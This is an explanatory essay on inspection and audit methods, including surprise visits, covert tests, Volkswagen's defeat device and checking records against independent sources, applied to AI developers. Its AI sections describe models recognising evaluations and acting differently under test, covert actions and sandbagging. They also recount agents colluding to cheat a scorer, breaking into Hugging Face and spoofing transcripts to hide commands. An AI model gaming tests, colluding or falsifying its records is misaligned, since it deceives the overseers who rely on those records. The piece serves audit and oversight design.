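Even a short warning can change what inspectors find. In Las Vegas, casinos, hotels and shopping malls often contain several restaurants, and an inspector may visit a number of them in one trip. Only the first is taken by surprise, because word can reach the others while the inspector is busy. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020 to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. Inspectors gave a restaurant 21 per cent more demerits when it came first, and cited it for 31 per cent more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was concentrated in problems that staff could fix quickly.

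Scheduling inspections in advance weakens them. From May 2020, because of the pandemic, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, inspected places such as hospital and nursing-home kitchens by video call, sometimes by prior arrangement. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) found that inspectors recorded 41 per cent fewer violations this way. Violations missed on camera could explain some of that drop, but the drop was even larger, at 53 per cent, for five violations that inspectors detect with the same tests in person or by video. When inspectors next came in person, they found 28 per cent more violations than before the change, which suggests that kitchens had become less careful once they could anticipate inspections.

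The evidence from drug factories is suggestive but less rigorous. The US Food and Drug Administration has generally inspected American factories unannounced but given foreign ones notice, often weeks ahead. In January 2014 it began trying short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in 2019 that the rate of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent during the trial. There was no comparison group, so stricter inspectors or a worse selection of factories could account for some of the rise. The agency ended the trial in 2015. It later ran another in India and China, and in May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

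The most rigorous test of unannounced inspections found that surprise had almost no effect. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before. Inspectors came on those two days at eleven hospitals and about three months early at the other twelve.

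The inspectors made 16,202 assessments against 113 indicators of good practice. Hospitals inspected without notice fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of assessments, compared with 96.5 per cent for hospitals given notice. After statistical adjustment, the hospitals inspected without notice did 0.6 percentage points worse, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of five points, and the result rules out one that large.

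In a Dutch study, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited nursing homes first without warning and later with it. The unannounced visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received. Announced visits were better for examining how the home was organised.

### Why the results differ

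A warning helps only a firm that has a reason to prepare. Las Vegas restaurants must display their grades publicly, and inspectors can close them. The Danish trial had no such stakes, since the hospitals knew that the results would not be published or affect their accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may therefore have done nothing to prepare. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. Both groups were also doing well, so they had few problems to hide.

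Surprise adds most when inspectors are checking conduct that a firm can change quickly and change back afterwards. A cook can throw out spoiled food in five minutes, but a hospital can't train its nurses or write a year of patient notes in that time. For things that take longer to change, an inspector may do better to announce the visit, so that the right people and documents are there.

Some health systems compromise by giving hospitals short notice of an inspection, such as 48 hours, which is enough time to tidy a ward but not to reorganise it. Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for its hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

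Even a completely unannounced visit stops being a surprise once it begins. American hospitals get no warning of visits from the Joint Commission, the body that accredits them, but the visits are intense and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a 2017 study, led by Michael Barnett, of deaths among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. At major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 per cent.

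The overall difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Infections and most other measures of patient safety did not improve, so staff don't seem to have saved lives by following the inspectors' checklist more closely. Barnett compared the effect to traffic slowing when drivers see a police car. If that is right, inspectors who stay for several days see staff behaving better than usual, and they probably learn most about an ordinary week in their first hours on site.

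### What happens after the inspector leaves

Inspections are also meant to change how firms behave afterwards. In California, where the law forbids unauthorised advance notice, the workplace-safety regulator chose some employers for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the uninspected group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

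The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, in which OSHA used a lottery to choose among 13,251 workplaces, most of them with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, serious injuries fell by only 3 per cent at the workplaces the lottery selected, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The result was weak partly because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected, and within three years it inspected about a quarter of those it had not selected.

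Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a higher effect for an actual inspection, with 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries prevented per inspection. The more cautious analysis gives 0.8. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost between about $1,400 and $4,300. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a different method, based on the injury rate at which a workplace became a priority for inspection, and also found a reduction, which was clearest in manufacturing.

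Inspections probably prevent injuries, though estimates of how many differ widely. None of these studies isolates the effect of surprise, because they compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones and include no group inspected with advance warning.

### Posing as a customer

In a covert test, the inspector never appears as an inspector, which avoids the problem at the mine gate. The largest such test concerned shell companies, which exist only on paper and can hide who owns money. Under international standards, anyone who sets up a company for a client should establish the client's identity. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in over 180 countries, as they describe in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*.

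Among the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and nearly half of those asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers also varied the emails at random. Mentioning the international rules made firms no more likely to ask for identification, but offering extra money to avoid the rules made them much less likely to.

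Someone reading each country's laws and policies could easily have ranked the havens last. The emails are limited evidence, though, because some firms might have asked for documents later, before completing the sale, and American firms often had no duty under domestic law to ask. When a covert test shows that a firm didn't take a step, someone still has to establish that a rule required that step.

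The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has covertly tested regulators. In 2007 its investigators invented two companies and applied for licences to buy devices containing radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one company a licence within 28 days without visiting it. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them the devices. The investigators abandoned the other application, in Maryland, after the state said it would inspect the premises first.

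The commission tightened its checks, and in 2016 the office reported on a second test with three invented companies. Two regulators refused them, but a third issued a licence after accepting the applicant's assurances about security measures the company had not yet taken. The false application showed that an official might still accept a promise in place of a check, which a review of the commission's stricter written procedures would not have revealed.

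Covert tests are also possible with the subject's consent. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent people trained to act as patients into primary-care practices in New Jersey to measure the quality of care and check whether the doctors' notes matched it. Of the 64 doctors and other clinicians there, 59 had volunteered to take part, but the visits were unannounced.

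### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Carmakers used to prove that a model met pollution limits by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a published pattern of speeds. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

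Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval for its next models, Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect a test. According to the EPA, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helped because nobody steers a car being tested on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full, and otherwise it reduced them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

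The road tests worked because they removed the conditions that the car's software used to detect a test. An unannounced visit to the laboratory would not have helped, because the software would have detected those conditions on any date. Re-performance would also have failed, since an independent laboratory that followed the official procedure exactly would have got the same clean result.

### AI models that recognise tests

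An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody has programmed it to. Models learn from text that includes discussion of AI testing, and test questions often have recognisable features, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

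AI models sometimes write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic said that such remarks appeared in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. Such figures are a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also suppressed some of the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, so the original results had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

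The same problem complicates claims that training has made a model safer. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by withholding information or deliberately underperforming. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

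Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo, an outside assessor, saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results would reveal little without substantial further experiments.

OpenAI has since tried a remedy similar to testing a car on the road. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes deployment simulation. The company takes past conversations between users and an earlier model, with measures to protect privacy, and has the new model respond in the same situations. It uses the responses to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. Because real people wrote the prompts, the conversations have few of the features that would help the model recognize a test.

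*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, compares such forecasts with what happened after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time. The model also suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. This supports the claim that the model can't easily tell the simulation from ordinary use, but not the stronger claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model doesn't realise it is being tested.

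Deployment simulation is weakest for models working as agents and for rare behaviour, where the stakes may be highest. An agent's actions depend on files, network services and the results of its earlier actions, which are hard to recreate convincingly. If a model did something dangerous once in a million conversations, replaying 100,000 of them would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Developers therefore still need difficult, artificial tests for rare dangers, even though these are the ones models most easily recognise as tests. Replaying old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the earlier model lacked.

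### Surprising the company

A company can stage its conduct even if its model behaves the same way everywhere. Deployment simulation could establish how a model responds to users, but not whether staff read the alerts from the company's monitoring system or whether former employees can still reach the model's weights. An inspector would need to check the company itself without warning. The checks might look like this:

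| Promise | Unannounced check | What staff could do with a day's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the model's weights | Copy the access list directly from the system and ask why each person is on it | Remove names, then restore them later |
| Staff monitor AI agents that work inside the company | Choose an agent that is running now and find out who read its latest alerts | Switch on the monitor and clear the backlog |
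| The public model refuses dangerous requests | Make such requests from ordinary accounts on random days | Tighten the filters for a week |
| Staff report and investigate incidents | Stage a harmless incident and follow what happens | Remind everyone of the procedure |

A developer's staff could hide violations much faster than the miners at Upper Big Branch, because they can change permissions or settings in seconds. An inspector who signs in at reception and then asks for the access list may already be too late. She would do better to arrange read-only access to the relevant systems in advance and copy the list before telling anyone. She should also ask for the change history, to see whether anyone removed names that morning.

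Surprise would add little when an inspector is checking promises that take months to keep. A developer can't assemble a team of safety testers or run a long series of pre-release experiments between her call announcing the visit and her arrival. An announced visit also lets her interview the people who did the work and examine their results at length.

Outsiders can already run one kind of covert test, because anyone can open an account with a public AI service. A tester could send the same prohibited requests every week, at random times and from different accounts, and see whether the safeguards weaken after an update. If the company detected the requests and closed an account, that would be evidence that its controls work, provided the account was an ordinary one that the company had no other reason to watch.

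Some developers also let approved customers use models with fewer restrictions, for example for security research. A tester could apply on behalf of an invented laboratory, as the congressional investigators did with their invented companies, and see whether the developer checks that the laboratory exists. To avoid deceiving the developer without its consent, the tester could first get it to agree to an unspecified number of false applications over the coming year. Only one or two senior people should know about the agreement, and they should have no role in approving applications.

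## Checking reports against records and independent measurements

To detect forged records, an auditor has to compare them with evidence that the firm did not produce for her or cannot easily alter. If a manufacturer's file holds a delivery note for machine parts dated 14 March, the haulage company's log should show a lorry at the factory that day. A purchasing clerk can quickly write a false delivery note, but he would need help from someone at the haulage company to make its log match.

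### Writing directly to the bank

An auditor can check how much cash a company has by asking its bank for confirmation. American auditors have also had to confirm customers' debts since 1939, after the auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins failed to detect fictitious inventory and customer debts. According to the PCAOB (2023), those auditors had carried out other checks but had not sought confirmation.

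The current rule, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and adds a requirement for cash that third parties hold for the company. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, writes directly to the bank and receives its reply directly. She can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which may give better evidence than asking whether the company's figure is correct, though fewer recipients may answer. If the bank sends its reply to the company, she has to ask the bank to reply again to her, and a reply given only by telephone counts as no reply. She should be suspicious if the reply is unsigned or comes from a different address from the one she wrote to. Instead of writing, she can check the information at its source, for example on the bank's secure website.

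Most of these rules are meant to keep the company's staff away from the correspondence. Even so, PCAOB inspectors have found audits in which the company's staff helped send the requests or receive the replies. Many banks now answer only through an electronic service, so the auditor also has to check that the company can't override the service's controls.

The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider anything they know about the respondent's motives or ties to the company.

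### The missing cash at Wirecard

EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade without discovering that much of its cash was missing. Wirecard claimed that partner companies processed payments in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held large sums for it in Singapore. According to a Financial Times investigation, published in The Irish Times as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, EY did not ask the Singapore bank, OCBC, about the money between 2016 and 2018, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting, said that auditing guidelines already required auditors to control the delivery of confirmations.

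In March 2016 the trustee almost exposed the fraud by contradicting Wirecard's story, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's managers rushed to find an explanation, and the trustee then told EY that he did hold the cash. With a reply from OCBC, EY would not have had to decide which of his answers to believe. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence.

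In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate press allegations. KPMG (2020) reported that almost all the documents it received were electronic copies it could not authenticate, and that it received no bank confirmations for the trustee accounts from 2016 to 2018. Wirecard had by then told its auditors that the money had moved to the Philippines. KPMG did obtain two letters, dated March 2020 and addressed to EY, in which banks appeared to confirm that Wirecard companies were the beneficiaries of the funds. It declined to vouch for the letters. It wanted the banks' central departments to confirm the balances directly, but said the pandemic had delayed this. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue from the partner companies existed.

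In June 2020 the banks told EY that the paperwork was spurious. Wirecard reported in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that €1.9 billion was in doubt, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Four days later, the management board said in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the money probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency that week.

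EY called the fraud elaborate and said that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover" one like it. That defence has some force for the 2020 letters, since someone had forged bank correspondence. It is much weaker for the three earlier years, when OCBC received no query from EY, according to a person briefed on the matter. Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duty in those three audits, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, began in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

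### The books a firm keeps for itself

A firm that deceives its inspectors still needs accurate information to run its business, so its internal records are often more accurate than the ones it shows them. The law required Massey's examiners at the Upper Big Branch mine, where guards warned miners of approaching inspectors, to write every hazard in examination books that inspectors and miners could read. In its December 2011 report on the explosion at the mine, MSHA said that Massey had kept a second set of books on production and maintenance for internal use, and that these described hazards missing from the official ones. Massey could legally keep internal books, but it broke the law by leaving the hazards out of the official ones.

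MSHA discovered the second set of books only while investigating 29 deaths. An inspector on an ordinary visit would have had to know that the internal books existed, ask for them, and compare both sets for the same shifts. A hazard recorded in Tuesday's maintenance book, for example, should also appear in Tuesday's examination book.

Auditors who check working conditions in clothing factories look for the same kind of mismatch. Suppose a factory's timesheets show that nobody worked on Sundays. The auditor asks for the log of broken needles, which the factory keeps so that no fragment ends up in a shirt. The log shows that a needle broke at seven o'clock on a Sunday evening, because the people who falsified the timesheets forgot to change it.

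False records are common in this kind of audit. In his 2021 book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University analysed more than 40,000 factory audits from 2011 to 2017 and estimated that about 45 per cent relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information. The audits came from particular countries and industries, so the figure can't be generalised to all factories. It may also be too low, because undetected forgeries would have been counted as reliable records.

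Factories have learned to make their false records agree with each other. *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops*, a 2006 BusinessWeek investigation, described a Chinese pen factory that had failed several audits for its American customer. The factory hired a consultant, who advised it on creating authentic-looking records and suggested keeping workers with grievances away on audit day. It then passed. Auditors can respond by asking for more obscure records, such as electricity bills or canteen orders, because each additional record is one more that a factory has to forge and may get wrong.

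### Coal dust

Breathing coal dust causes black lung disease, so American law limits how much of it a mine's air may contain. For decades, mine operators did much of the sampling themselves. A miner wore a small pump that drew air through a filter during the shift, and the company mailed the filter to the government, which weighed it. A company could lower the reading by running the pump in clean air or removing some of the dust before mailing the filter.

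In 1991 the Department of Labor accused the operators of more than 800 mines of tampering with about 4,700 dust samples. Its evidence was a pale spot in the middle of many of the filters, as if someone had blown the dust off. The operators replied that rough handling, such as dropping the filter or stepping on the hose, could leave the same mark. In a test case, a judge ruled that the government had not proved deliberate tampering, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998. The spots would persuade most investigators, but they were not enough for a penalty because they did not rule out an innocent cause.

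Since 2016, underground mines have had to use continuous personal dust monitors. The device weighs dust as it collects it, shows the miner the reading during the shift and stores the data, which the operator sends to MSHA electronically. Nobody has to mail in a filter, and miners no longer wait days to learn that the air was bad. But the company still hands out the monitors, and if one is left hanging in clean air, its readings will be accurate for that spot but won't show what the miner breathed.

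### Sulphur from power plants

Satellites can provide measurements that a firm cannot alter. Chinese power plants have instruments in their chimneys that continuously measure sulphur dioxide and report it to the government. From July 2014, existing plants had to meet tougher limits of 50 milligrams per cubic metre in "key regions" and 200 in most other places. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, found that plants' reported concentrations fell by 13.9 per cent on average.

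The researchers then compared the reports with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide above the plants. In the regions with the looser limits, the two sources broadly agreed. In the key regions, the plants reported large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm. Plants had the most reason to cheat there, because the limit was hardest to meet.

This is strong evidence about plants as a group but weak evidence about any one of them. A satellite reading covers an area more than ten kilometres across, which may include a steelworks and several thousand coal stoves, and wind blows the gas about. The satellite also detects the total sulphur dioxide in the air, whereas the chimney instrument records its concentration in the exhaust, so a plant that halved the concentration but burned twice as much coal would not change the satellite reading. A regulator could use the comparison to decide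 which plants to visit with its own instruments.

### Readings just below the limit

An auditor can sometimes detect false reports from the reports alone. Suppose a factory is allowed to emit up to 100 units of dust, and its file contains 60 readings between 95 and 100 but only 20 between 100 and 105. True readings usually vary smoothly, so an auditor would expect roughly equal numbers in these two narrow bands. If each of the 80 readings were equally likely to fall on either side of the limit, 60 or more would fall below it less than once in 100,000 times.

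*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) checked the pollution figures reported by Chinese cities, which earned a "blue-sky day" whenever their pollution index was 100 or lower. Between 2001 and 2010, about half of the cities had a suspicious break in their reported figures at 100. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers found that readings from auditors paid by the factories also bunched just within the limit.

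Accurate readings can also bunch. A plant manager who turns up the filters whenever the reading approaches 100 will record many real readings of 98. The auditor needs a second measurement to tell this manager from one who writes down 98 when the instrument shows 130. The test also works less well once firms know about it, because someone inventing numbers can easily spread them out.

From 2012 the Chinese government installed automatic air monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing, so that nobody had to record them by hand. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by about 35 per cent as soon as a city's monitors became automatic, which suggests that the earlier figures had been much too low. Some officials then began tampering with the monitors. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed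 cotton into the air inlets of monitoring stations, and a court convicted seven people the following year.

### Comparing AI promises with releases

Outsiders can rarely see an AI developer's internal records, but they can compare its safety framework with what it later releases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, does this for the largest companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several apparent departures from these frameworks. A watchdog looks for broken promises, so these cases don't show how often companies keep them.

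The simplest case concerns xAI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company promised to publish a safety framework. It produced a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. In the August version, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Both numbers came from xAI, and a company's own publications are good evidence when they count against it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time. An auditor would note how close that is to the limit, though a single score can't show whether results bunch just below it.

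Google's case depends on which model users were running. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model and its tests.

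Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. This is plausible but unproved. If Google ran the extra evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results in time. A dated test log naming the exact model version would settle both questions.

Records could not settle the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, because the two sides disagree about what OpenAI's safety framework required rather than about what the company did. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not fully applied them. It concluded that the company had breached SB 53, a California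 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company replied to the Midas Project that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler judged the wording unambiguous.

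A company can also change the promise. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and in February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it had published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic would probably pass an audit against that document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Anyone comparing a promise with a release therefore needs a copy of the version in force on the release date, preferably one the company doesn't host.

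In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of such protection. A company with strong security may have good reasons not to describe it, while one that publicises its efforts well could score highly without doing much.

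### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and outside investigators each published on 26 August. The outside investigation is unusual because it used raw operating records rather than the company's account of them.

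For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They read, mostly with AI help, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

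OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a store of software packages and began working together to cheat the program that scored them. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

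OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. METR then checked for gaps, much as an auditor picks payments from the ledger instead of the manager's file. It chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small pieces missing.

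The records themselves were not entirely reliable. To hide their cheating from the scorer, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the examples were small and obvious trials, but METR said it might have missed subtler ones. The agents may also have been able to alter the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines running it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important.

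Three people could not read all the text, so METR relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents were not independent reviewers, because the same model had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to a Hugging Face program without making clear that the change was deceptive, though it had been submitted with stolen credentials and a harmless-looking label. METR said that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

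OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of them about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some background on how the main model was trained. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

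METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their review. The public therefore has METR's reading of the records and OpenAI's report on the same events, but nobody independent has compared the two line by line.

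### The records a safety step leaves behind

The Hugging Face investigation began after something had gone badly wrong. An auditor checking whether a developer routinely keeps its safety promises would need more ordinary records. Most developers already keep them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tracking which version of a model they trained and accounting for computing time.

| Reported safety step | Record to compare it with | What a mismatch would look like |
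|---|---|---|
| Staff tested the model before release | Computing logs that show when each test ran and on which version | The tests ran on an earlier version, or after launch |
| The model scored below the danger threshold | Original results, with dates that staff can't change | An earlier, higher score that the published report omits |
| A senior person approved the release | The approval record and the time the model became available | The approval came two days after the launch |
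| The company declared every large model it trained | Training logs and total computing use | A month of heavy computing that matches no declared model |
| Staff read the alerts about AI agents | The alert system's log of who opened each one | Nobody opened the alerts for three weeks |

The comparison depends on when the developer can no longer alter the record. If the developer sends an outside body a copy of each test result on the day the test ends, the developer's staff can't improve the score in the week before launch. To avoid revealing the result immediately, the developer could send a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and disclose the file later. Anyone could then recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the file had changed. This method would also have answered METR's question about the "pre-registered thresholds" that OpenAI did not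 disclose during the gpt-oss review.

If a developer rents its computers, an auditor could ask the cloud company how much computing the developer used each month, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's bank to confirm a balance. The auditor could then compare the total with the developer's training and test logs. The reply would show how much computing took place but not what it was for. Some cloud companies also have a financial interest in the developers, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google trains its own models largely in its own data centres, so an auditor would have no outside company to ask.

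Developers could adapt to these checks as factories have. A company that knows an auditor will look for a test log can run a short, easy test to create one. The auditor would therefore learn little about the testers' effort from the log alone.

### Proving which model ran

In November 2026 Anthropic published work on provable inference, which aims to let an outsider verify which model produced a given output. Inference means running a trained model. In schemes of this kind, the developer typically commits to a fingerprint of the model's weights and later has to show that the model with that fingerprint would produce the output in question from a particular input. A checker might test this by regenerating a random sample of recorded outputs on computers that the developer doesn't control.

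A proof like this could have settled the argument about Deep Think. If Google had linked its safety evaluations to a fingerprint of the tested model, and had proved which model answered users on 12 February, anyone could have checked whether the two models matched. Such proofs would also stop a developer from showing evaluators a cautious model and selling customers a different one.

The proof would not show whether the safety tests were any good, whether anyone acted on the results, or how the developer had trained the model. It also would not reveal a second model running on machines the developer had left out of the scheme. A proof covers only what the fingerprint covers, so it would still succeed if a developer removed the filters around a model without changing its weights.

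The spoofed transcripts at OpenAI would probably have passed such a check too, because the model wrote the commands that appear in them. Only the record of what the computer then ran was false. To catch that, an investigator would need a separate log of the computer's activity, stored where the agents could not reach it.

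## Interviewing staff and hearing from insiders

Some of what an inspector needs to know is never written down. Guards at the Upper Big Branch mine gave their warnings over the radio, and a former dispatcher had to explain in testimony how the warnings reached the miners.

In the payments example, the file might show that the finance manager approved $80,000 for machine parts without a delivery note, but not that the finance director had phoned and told her to pay at once because the supplier was threatening to stop deliveries. An auditor can ask her whether she knew the procedure required the note, whether she objected, who made the decision and how often this happens. The auditor can also talk to the people who cover for her. If none of them has heard of the $50,000 threshold, nobody applies the control while she is on holiday.

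### How to ask

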